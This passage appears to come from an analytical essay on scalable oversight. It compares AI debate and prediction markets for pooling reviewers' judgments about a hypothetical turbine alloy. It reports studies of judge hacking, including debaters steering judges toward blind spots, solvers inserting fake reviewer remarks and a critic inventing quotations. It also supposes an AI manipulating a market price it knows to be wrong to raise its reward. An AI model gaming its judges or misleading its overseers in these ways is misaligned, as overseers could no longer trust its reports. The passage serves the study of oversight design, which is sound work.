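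It is also unclear why diversity helped. The diverse judges differed both in their underlying model and in the personal background the researchers assigned them, and they were already more accurate than the copies before the debate began. The researchers didn't test voting on diverse panels, so a simple vote among those judges might have done as well as the discussion.

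## Polarization and prior beliefs

Human reviewers come to a panel with prior beliefs. The metallurgist may have seen similar alloys fail, while the turbine operator may have used one for years without trouble. They will probably disagree about the report before reading it. A debate or a market could bring their views closer together or push them further apart.

Polarization occurs when people's opinions move further toward the side they already favored. Disagreement is a gap between opinions, and it can last for years without growing. Confirmation bias is a fault in how a person handles evidence, such as looking mainly for support for what they already believe. It can cause polarization, but people can also polarize without it.

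Careful people don't polarize just because they start with different beliefs. If two reviewers agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, it moves both in the same direction, even if they still end up far apart. They move in opposite directions only if they disagree about how to weigh the evidence.

### How two careful judges can move apart

Suppose reviewer A thinks the blades have a 60% chance of lasting and reviewer B thinks 40%. They read the same debate. The defender cites the manufacturer's laboratory, which found that the blades will last, and the challenger cites an insurer's laboratory, which found that they won't. From experience, A believes the manufacturer's laboratory is right 80% of the time and the insurer's 60%. B's experience has been the reverse. Both assume that the laboratories err independently.

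For A, the first finding multiplies the odds that the blades will last by 4 (0.8/0.2) and the second multiplies them by 2/3 (0.4/0.6), so the odds rise from 1.5 to 4, a probability of 80%. For B, the same findings multiply the odds by 1.5 and 1/4, so the odds fall from 2/3 to 1/4, a probability of 20%. The gap between the reviewers has grown from 20 percentage points to 60, although both used everything they heard and calculated correctly.

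If the debaters had presented the laboratories' track records and these had supported B, A and B would have moved in the same direction, ending at 36% and 20%. With a panel like this, an argument about the laboratories is more useful than another argument about the blades.

Simulations also show that polarization has more than one possible cause. In *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018) found that simulated agents who made no reasoning errors could still sort themselves into like-minded clusters. Broadcasting true information to everyone reduced the clustering but didn't end it. In another simulation study, *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, confirmation bias alone was enough to polarize a group. An overseer who sees a panel polarize therefore can't conclude that anyone reasoned badly.

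### What happens when people read or talk

The classic experiment is in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They gave 48 students descriptions of two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and each reported that reading both had strengthened its original view.

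The second finding has held up less well than the first. The students estimated how much their own views had changed, but later researchers who measured views before and after people saw the evidence often found little polarization. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock ran three large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found that people's views did not generally shift away from unwelcome evidence.

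Even the first finding is ambiguous, because it can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts a well-founded belief. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, raise this problem for research on political bias. Members of different parties also hold different prior beliefs, so party loyalty may not be why they judge evidence differently.

Sunstein has studied **group polarization**, the tendency of a like-minded group to end a discussion with a more extreme version of its initial view. In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie gathered about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado, to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups from their own city. In private answers afterward, the Boulder groups had generally become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.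 Sunstein attributes such shifts to members hearing mostly one side's arguments, wanting each other's approval, and becoming more confident when others agree with them. The topics were largely questions of value, so the experiment couldn't establish whether the groups had become less accurate.

Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, add more structure to discussion. The organizers recruit a random sample of the public and send participants a balanced briefing. Participants then talk in small mixed groups with a trained moderator, question experts from competing sides, and answer a confidential questionnaire. Researchers who examined the small groups in 21 of these polls found that they did not routinely polarize. It is hard to tell which safeguard is responsible, since the polls use all of them together.

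People don't seem to need politically mixed groups to make each other more accurate. In an experiment with 1,120 participants, reported in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) put people in all-Republican or all-Democratic groups and asked them factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Each person gave an estimate, then revised it twice after seeing the average estimate of others in their own party. Individual beliefs became 35% more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). The two parties' estimates also moved closer together, although neither party had seen the other's.

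This can happen because people whose first estimates are accurate tend to revise them less. Suppose the blades will last 15,000 hours and three optimistic reviewers estimate 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000, for an average of 24,000. If the first moves only to 17,000, the second stays at 24,000 and the third moves to 28,000, the average falls to 23,000, which is closer to the truth even though none of them heard from a pessimist.

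*Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) notes that the participants earned money for accuracy, and Becker cautions that a group with other motives might behave differently. AI groups may also gain less. Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with language models playing Democrats and Republicans. The average error fell by 33% of the true value in the human groups, but by only 8% in the best set-up that relied on prompts alone, which used GPT-3.5. When the prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, it fell by 1%. Training GPT-3.5 on the human participants' answers increased the fall to 22%, though the model was tested on the same questions it had been trained on.

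### Which features of structure seem to matter

Simply reminding people of political parties can keep them from learning from one another. Sloane's *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* describes an experiment in which 2,400 Republicans and Democrats read a graph of Arctic sea ice. Nearly 40% of the Republicans and 26% of the Democrats wrongly thought it showed the ice increasing. After they exchanged answers anonymously in mixed groups, more than 85% of each party read it correctly. When the researchers displayed the two parties' logos at the bottom of the screen, the improvement disappeared.

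In *Probabilistic Social Learning Improves the Public's Detection of Misinformation* (2020), people judged whether online content was true. Partisan differences in their judgments remained when participants exchanged yes-or-no verdicts but disappeared when they exchanged probabilities.

Who chooses the information also matters. *Enhancing the Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Derreumaux, 2023) let people decide whether to see Republicans' or Democrats' estimates of how a gun law had affected crime. They favored their own party's estimates, which reduced the gain in accuracy.

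The Colorado groups had none of these protections, and they were discussing policy instead of estimating a number. This comparison across studies is only suggestive, but the manufacturer could easily follow the more successful designs by having reviewers exchange probabilities anonymously, without showing who works for the department that wants the alloy approved.

### Debate before judges with opposing views

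*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether structured debate works on judges with strong prior beliefs. The judges, 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, assessed specific claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with sources to cite, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. The study ran 448 sessions of each kind.

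| Judges | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Accuracy before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and skeptics by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was significant for mainstream judges but not for skeptics, and much of it came from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones. Among mainstream judges, this happened in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions.

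Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative than consultancy did. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

The test of prior beliefs was milder than it sounds, because the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start. People's general views of the pandemic apparently had little effect on how well they judged specific claims, such as how well cloth masks filter bacteria. Reviewers committed to opposite answers on the blades themselves would be harder to persuade. Debate corrected only a third of the wrong answers among judges who began at least 70% confident.

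Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges the human participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew their profiles, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. But profiles didn't make them agree with the human judges more often after debates (66% with profiles, 68% without). GPT-4o judges with profiles are therefore a poor way to predict how a divided human panel would vote. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, some AI judges moved further toward the beliefs the researchers had planted.

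### Judges who trust the system

Rahman's consultant was designed to be wrong about half the time. A deployed AI system is usually right, and judges know it, so the prior belief that distorts their judgment may be about the system rather than the subject.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

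After their research, participants had more confidence in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it, which can be a good reason to be more confident. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never contradicts a right one. Someone who finds nothing should then be 81% confident in the answer.

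But this can't explain a rise in average confidence across the wrong answers. In the example, 30% of searchers would discover the error and their confidence would drop to zero, so average confidence in a wrong answer would fall from 75% to 57%. The participants must have misread what they found or overestimated how often their searches would expose a mistake. Overestimation is plausible, because experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to help.

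In the extended version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report an earlier experiment that came closer to structured debate. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. That half was right 73% of the time and the other half 69%, a difference that wasn't significant. Reading both arguments helped when the model's answer was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. But the people who read both arguments had a worse Brier score for their final probabilities, so they weren't better at knowing when to be confident.

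Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple protocols, not multi-turn debates. They also knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight protocol had beaten a frontier model arguing for its own answer. That baseline is harder to beat than the one in most debate experiments, where the consultant has to defend a false answer half the time.

### Why a price can hide a split

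Reviewers in a market don't have to agree, and the price may not show whether they do. Suppose a market has two groups of reviewers with $500 each. One group thinks the blades have a 90% chance of lasting, the other thinks 10%, and both bet all their money. At a price of 50 cents, the optimists buy 1,000 "yes" shares and the pessimists buy 1,000 "no" shares, so every bet is matched. The price would also be 50 cents if everyone thought the chance was 50%.

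Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out how the price is set when traders have fixed budgets, care only about expected profit and are too small to move the price. Traders whose beliefs are above the price spend their whole budget on "yes", and those whose beliefs are below it spend theirs on "no". The market balances when the price equals the share of money held by traders whose beliefs are above it.

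This price can differ from the average belief. If six of nine reviewers with equal budgets put the chance at 70% and the other three put it at zero, the average belief is 47%, but the price is 67 cents because two thirds of the money is on "yes".

A price of π does put limits on the average. A share π of the money belongs to people who believe at least π, and at most they are certain of "yes". The rest belongs to people who believe at most π, and at the lowest they are certain of "no". The average belief, weighted by money, must therefore lie between

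π² and 2π − π².

At a price of 0.5, that means anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. At 0.9, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 0.99.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people bet everything on a small difference of opinion. If traders value every doubling of their wealth equally, the price equals the average belief, weighted by each trader's wealth. Under other common assumptions about how cautious traders are, the price was usually within about a percentage point of the average belief when beliefs were moderately spread out. They acknowledge that the price may not match the average when traders split into two groups with very different beliefs.

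Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objected that the case for markets depended only on the price being a good forecast, not on its being an average. That is fair if the manufacturer wants only a forecast. But neither reply helps it detect a split, since 0.5 is the correct average for both the divided crowd and the unsure one. Data on individual orders might help. Groeger's *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book* (2016) used such data to estimate traders' average belief, but the estimated ranges were too wide to rule out 0.5.

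Some traders may also bet out of loyalty, as fans do on their own team. Suppose three of the nine reviewers always bet on "yes" and the other six think the chance is 40%. In Manski's model the price stays at 0.40, because the six have enough money to absorb the loyal bets. Averaging all nine opinions would give 0.60 if the loyal reviewers reported certainty. With five loyal reviewers, the other four run out of money and the price rises to 0.56. If the other reviewers bet as cautiously as Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume, just three loyal reviewers raise the price from 0.40 to 0.60.

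### What an overseer sees

The table compares a panel of nine reviewers who are all unsure with a panel in which four assign a probability of 90%, four assign 10% and one assigns 50%. It assumes that reviewers don't learn from one another and that anyone at 50% votes by tossing a coin.

| What the overseer collects | All nine at 50% | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Five to four about half the time | Always five to four |
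| Average probability | 50% | 50% |
| Price with fixed budgets | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Final LMSR price, ample money | 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50 or 0.90, depending on who trades last |
| Each reviewer's probability | Nine reports of 50% | Two opposed camps |

When judges are split, an LMSR market's trading record shows the price swinging back and forth, but the final price alone doesn't reveal the split. A structured debate can hide just as much if it ends with a bare vote. Collecting each judge's probability and written reasons as well, as in Rahman's experiment, takes little extra effort.

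The unsure reviewers probably need more evidence about the blades, such as another creep test. For the divided panel, the manufacturer should first find out which sources each camp trusts. If the camps disagree about the two laboratories, another result from either one could drive them further apart, and a debater who knew which laboratory each camp trusted could exploit the division. Comparing the laboratories' past results with how the blades they tested later performed would give both camps a reason to move in the same direction.

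## Manipulation of judges and of prices

Manipulation here means trying to move a pooled judgment away from what the evidence supports. In a debate, the attacker tries to do this by persuading the judges. For example, a debater that knows which laboratory each reviewer trusts can use that knowledge to win without being right. Winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking. In a market, the attacker spends money to move the price.

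A trader who pushes an LMSR price the wrong way expects to lose a calculable sum, and has to pay again to manipulate the next market. A debater, by contrast, can reuse a misleading argument with almost no effort. If it works on one panel, it may work on a thousand reports, and the main risk is that the opponent exposes it.

### Rhetoric inside a debate

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far rhetoric can sway human judges who hear both sides. In debates about four detective stories with known solutions, two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of them guilty, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment: the pull of first impressions, a liking for longer answers, a failure to notice faulty logic, or respect for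 technical language. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half of these debates, so the researchers could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

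Speaking order also seemed to matter. Judges chose the rewritten side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. They were right in 63% of debates where the truthful side spoke first and 41% where it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, so this 22-point gap compares two stories with two others, which may have been harder. A developer can guard against order effects by presenting each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

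The 8.6 points don't measure the usual effect of rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues selected the debates for influence before any person saw them. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models toward the rewritten side and moved none away. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent never answered the rewritten argument, although that answer is the protection debate is supposed to provide. On the other hand, the debaters were following instructions, and a debater trained to win might find more effective rhetoric.

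About 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a technique. They ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants were asked about techniques after giving their verdicts, so some may have found fault with a side because they had already rejected it. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. It might help to tell the turbine reviewers to decide based on the calibration log and ignore the tone of the argument, though nobody in this study tested this.

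### Steering toward a blind spot

A debater can also exploit a judge without rhetoric. In recursive debate, the debaters split a claim until one small question is left for the judge, and their moves determine which question that is. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues, as summarised by Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, so a low average error rate is not enough if the judge errs badly on any claim an adversary can reach.

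The prime-counting game shows how this could happen. There are 31 primes below 128, and a dishonest defender claims 32. Suppose the judge classifies every number correctly except 91, which looks prime but is 7 times 13. At each split, the defender assigns the extra prime to the half that contains 91. An honest challenger has to pick the half with the false count, so after seven splits only 91 is left, and the judge rules for the defender. A judge who is wrong about fewer than 1% of the numbers can therefore decide every debate about the total incorrectly.

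Here the challenger could defend itself by pointing out that 7 times 13 is 91, but this defense fails if the judge can't follow the correction or won't believe it.

The defender also has to find the blind spot, but training amounts to a long search for whatever wins. Suppose a judge gets 2% of possible final questions wrong, and a debater can steer toward any one of 50. If the errors are scattered at random, the chance that the judge gets at least one of the 50 wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. With 200 questions to choose from, it is 98%. The judge would still score 98% on a test of randomly chosen questions.

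### Debate by jury

*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) proposes debate by jury as a partial remedy. Several people judge the debate, so a blind spot unique to one judge no longer decides the outcome.

Suppose each of the nine turbine reviewers gets 10% of possible final questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. The majority gets a question wrong only if at least five reviewers do, which happens for about one question in 1,100. A debater with 50 questions to choose from would find one that fools the majority 4% of the time, compared with 99.5% of the time for a single reviewer. Asking the same reviewer again wouldn't help, because each reviewer's errors are systematic, but asking the others does, because their errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's.

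If the same 2% of questions fool everybody, the debater's chance of finding one is 64% whatever the size of the jury. If a question fools most jurors but not all, a jury does worse than one judge because, as Voudouris warns, combining votes can amplify a shared bias. The misleading chart, for example, fools a majority of nine reviewers more often than it fools a single reviewer. The effective number of judges therefore needs to be measured on the kind of question that trained debaters seek out, because it may look much higher on ordinary questions.

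Carro and colleagues found that when most of a jury of identical AI judges shared a planted false belief, majority voting preserved the error. But the debaters didn't know what the judges believed, so the results show how juries do on average. No published experiment has tested a jury against debaters trained to find its weaknesses.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes letting the challenger overwrite the judge's answers on a small fraction ε of questions. The proposal assumes that the judge doesn't make too many errors, though nobody knows which answers are wrong.

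In the prime game, suppose the challenger may overwrite the answer for one of the 128 numbers. An honest challenger can defeat the false claim of 32 primes by correcting the answer on 91. But a dishonest challenger could also defeat the true claim of 31 by leaving the wrong answer on 91 in place and steering the debate there. One wrong answer is enough to defeat an exact count, but not the claim that there are at least 20 primes below 128. The defender knows which answers the challenger will overwrite, so it can build its case from other primes, and it would still win if the challenger could overwrite eleven answers. The rule favours claims that have more evidence than they need. A case for the turbine blades would do better under it if it rested on a dozen separate creep tests than if it rested on one.

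A complete list of overwritten answers would be far too long to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of the challenger before the debate and asking that copy, one question at a time, whether it would overwrite the answer. The developer would reset the copy after each question so that earlier questions can't influence it, and would sample questions to check that it stays within its allowance. But the copy would have to work out its whole strategy in advance. Irving thought it might be possible to build up the strategy during the debate but didn't know how.

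In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no known answers. Irving suggested having better-resourced teams re-examine some answers, and also raising ε until debates stop producing useful work and then lowering it a little. He admitted the second option wasn't great, because it sets the safety margin at whatever level still leaves debates useful. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or flattered, and a manipulator pushes their errors in a predictable direction. Dearnaley wanted AI systems to study human error in much more detail, but acknowledged that they would first have to be aligned enough to do the research honestly.

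### Training against a judge

The best evidence that debate can resist judge hacking comes from Kenton and colleagues. In their baseline, a model solving mathematics problems learned to write wrong solutions that a weaker judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The critic earned the share of the judge's votes that the solver didn't get. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

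Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. A model trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. This stability is more useful than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

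Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or from another reviewer. About 90% of its solutions had them 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic didn't show these habits late in training, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

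The critic learned to point out real gaps, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. By late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to, because it got no reward for doing so. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the developer restrains the players. Limits of up to 150 words worked here, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. In the turbine case, 150 words might be enough to explain the gap in the calibration log, but probably not a mistake in the creep model.

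The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline solver started hacking sooner under this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply slowed it further, so that accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the normal judge. Rebuttals had made almost no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their debaters. But the exchanges in the new experiment got worse, with the critic making up quotations from the solution and the solver replying with accusations and capital letters.

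In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues note that this is a fairly mild test, because a goal acquired in earlier training might be much harder to remove than an instruction.

They also tried simpler defences. Showing the judge two solutions at once led to faster hacking, and making the solver write in numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. A critic that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic.

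A debater can identify the right answer and still struggle to convince a weak judge of it. In a further experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict.

These results all concern mathematics problems with a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team notes that the model could already solve most of the problems at the start, and thinks this led the researchers to restrict its reasoning. With one good result and one mixed one, it is too early to rely on debate training for tasks like the turbine report, where persuasive but unsound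 arguments are probably harder for a judge to spot.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Most reward schemes have no critic. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model on its own verdicts, without an answer key, fails for a structural reason, because a judge's verdict on an answer it has been shown need not track whether the answer is correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how fast and how far this problem develops with separate judges. The study trained two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, with a judge's approval as the reward. The table covers the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters and answered 33% of the test questions correctly before this training.

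| Judge | Wrong solutions approved at the start | Wrong solutions approved in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. The strongest judge accepted one from the larger model in which every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

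No judge raised accuracy by more than about four percentage points for either model. When Wang used the true answers as the reward instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, while the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore don't explain the smaller model's failure to improve. Its accuracy stayed at about 32% when it was trained on true answers, so the judges probably did cause the collapses in its accuracy.

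Wang found evidence that the gap in ability between a judge and the model it grades doesn't explain the pace of hacking. The 3B judge had a larger advantage over the smaller model than the 7B judge had over the larger one, yet the smaller model reached the main threshold for fooling its judge 3.5 times sooner. How far hacking eventually went depended more on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training began. But 12 combinations of model and judge are too few to fully separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they graded, whereas scalable oversight is mainly concerned with judges smaller than the models they grade.

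The 7B and 8B judges in the table ended up approving between 47% and 89% of wrong answers, so a judge's size is a poor guide to how well it resists manipulation. A developer can learn more by testing the judge beforehand on answers known to be right or wrong.

### How a manipulator can pay for accuracy

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulating a market can be self-defeating. A manipulator who pushes the price the wrong way is making a bad bet, and whoever takes the other side profits.

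Suppose a careful reader of the turbine report would give the blades a 20% chance of lasting. An LMSR market opens at 0.5 with b = 100, and reading the report carefully costs a reviewer $50 worth of time. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.2 would earn an expected $19, so nobody reads it. Then the department that wants the alloy approved pushes the price up to 0.8, at an expected loss of $64. Moving the price from 0.8 to 0.2 would now earn an expected $83, which more than pays for the reading. If a reviewer does this, the price ends at 0.2, whereas without the manipulation it would have stayed at 0.5. Most of the reviewer's expected profit comes from the manipulator.

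The argument holds only if the manipulator is trading to move the price and has no better information than the other traders can get. Otherwise, betting against the manipulator would lose money.

The other traders must also suspect manipulation. The reviewer has to decide whether to read the report before knowing what it will reveal, and will spend the $50 only if there is a good chance that the price is badly wrong. In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders know how far manipulators push on average and allow for it, so the average push has no effect on the price, but they don't know which price a particular manipulator wants. That uncertainty makes information more valuable, which can make the price more accurate than it would be without a manipulator.

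The extra profit must then cover what it costs some of those traders to become informed, and they need enough money to move the price back. They also have to do it before anybody acts on the price, which here means before the manufacturer makes the blades. Finally, the bets must pay according to what really happens to the blades.

### One laboratory and 817 live markets

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested price manipulation in the laboratory by paying some traders a bonus for higher prices. The bonus did not make prices less accurate, because the other traders expected inflated offers and adjusted the prices at which they would trade.

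In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) found, less reassuringly, that the effects of manipulation can still be visible after 60 days. They made trades that shifted prices at random in 817 live markets on Manifold, a play-money platform, and tracked the prices hourly. The effects faded somewhat over that time. Markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probability estimates were harder to move.

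The two results are compatible, because the laboratory experiment met most of Hanson and Oprea's assumptions. Its traders already had relevant information, were paying attention, and could anticipate which way the manipulators would push. On a live platform, days may pass before a knowledgeable person looks at an obscure market, and that person may assume that an unexplained price change reflects real information. Play money also gives people less reason to correct a mistake. But the field experiment may understate the danger in one way, because a determined manipulator could trade again whenever the price began to recover.

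A market among nine reviewers on one alloy is more like the obscure live markets than the laboratory ones. The manufacturer could create some of the missing conditions by warning the reviewers that the department may trade and by paying someone to look for mistakes in the price.

### Insiders and people who can change the outcome

Most of the recent cases on large platforms involve traders who appear to have known the answer early. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes six newly created Polymarket accounts that bought "yes" shares, some for as little as ten cents, in the hours before the United States and Israel struck Iran in February 2026. Together the accounts made about $1.2 million. Bets on Google's annual search rankings, Taylor Swift's engagement and several OpenAI product launches have raised similar suspicions. The paper also cites Mitts and Ofir's estimate that suspicious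 trades on Polymarket earned about $143 million over two years.

Insider trading like this moves the price toward the truth, so it isn't manipulation in the sense used here, though it may be unfair or illegal. The manufacturer would benefit if the engineer who knew about the test rig traded on that knowledge. But a manipulator can look like an insider. Both may open a new account and make one large, unexplained purchase, so other traders have to guess which one they are seeing.

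According to Nechepurenko, existing methods for detecting informed trading work almost entirely after the event, because they use information such as whether the trader made a profit. To detect it while the market is open, Nechepurenko proposes measuring how much of a price's total movement came before the first public news. In a pilot study, a version of this measure that used the market's settlement time to estimate when the news came out couldn't distinguish the markets of interest from a comparison group. A large market isn't necessarily safe from insiders. The eight suspected cases in Nechepurenko's collection come from markets with between $148,000 and $2.57 billion in trading, and they don't cluster among the largest.

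Some traders can bring about the outcome they bet on, so they don't need to predict it. On an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, read out a list of words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. Armstrong did this openly, but someone who had bet on those words could have done the same.

In the turbine case, with b = 100, a technician who could secretly ruin the creep test could make nearly $161 by first buying "no" shares while the price of "yes" was 0.8. Random audits increase this incentive. If the manufacturer tests one claim in 50 and multiplies the payoffs by 50 to compensate, ruining a single test is worth about $8,000. Anyone who can affect a test, including an AI system with access to the program that checks its work, should therefore stay out of the market on it.

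When a panel settles the bets, traders can change the outcome by persuading the panel. A trader could buy "yes" shares and then give the panel whatever argument best exploits its blind spots. The market is therefore still vulnerable to judge hacking, and it also gives traders a financial incentive to attempt it.

### When the attacker knows the most

Hanson and Oprea's argument assumes that someone other than the manipulator can find the truth. But an AI system under oversight may know more about its own report than any reviewer could learn in a reasonable time.

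Suppose the AI knows that the blades will fail, but its training reward rises with the market price. The reviewers think the blades have a two in three chance of holding, and the AI pushes the price from 0.67 to 0.95. If a trusted test later settles the bets, the AI loses about $190, but a large enough reward would make up for that. Anyone who knew the truth could make nearly $300 by betting against the AI. But no reviewer knows it, and each may reasonably wonder whether the AI has good evidence that the reviewers missed.

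If the reviewers realise what the AI is doing, they can ignore its trade and move the price back to 0.67. That undoes the manipulation, but the price is still far too high because it reflects only what the other traders know, and they don't know the claim is false.

Unlike the operator of a public market, the developer sets the AI's reward, so it knows at least that part of the AI's stake in the price and can warn the other traders. It could also stop rewarding the AI for a high price, or keep the AI out of the market. But the reviewers lose any honest information the AI could have given them if they discount everything it does or if the developer keeps it out.

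Structured debate handles this situation better in one respect, because the dishonest debater's opponent can be a copy of the same model that knows as much as it does. A market can include a similar opponent by letting a second copy trade purely for profit. If that copy also knows that the blades will fail, it can collect the $300 by pushing the price toward zero. This works only if the copies don't collude and the bets eventually pay according to a real test. If a panel settles the bets instead and is likely to approve the blades, the second copy will leave the price high.

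## Thin markets and the cost of each judgment

Other traders can correct a manipulated price only if they are paying attention and have money to bet. A thin market has so few traders or so little money that its price carries little information.

A market among the nine turbine reviewers could be thin for several reasons. If they trade only with each other and just three are paying attention, a reviewer who offers to buy "yes" at 70 cents may wait all week for a seller. If each has only $10 to bet, a reviewer who is certain that the test rig drifts may not be able to move the price far. If all nine think the blades have a 70% chance of lasting, nobody has a reason to trade, and an onlooker can't tell whether they agree or are ignoring the market.

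More traders and more money might not be enough to fix a thin market. *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020) points out that a rational person may choose not to bet even when other traders are available.

### Why careful traders refuse to bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, trade and common knowledge* that private information alone gives rational traders no reason to bet with one another. Their example also works for turbine blades. Suppose a test of the alloy gives a reading from 1 to 5, and two reviewers each know only roughly what it was. Both know everything in this table except the actual reading.

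| Reading | Chance of this reading | Chance the blades last | What the metallurgist can tell | What the engineer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

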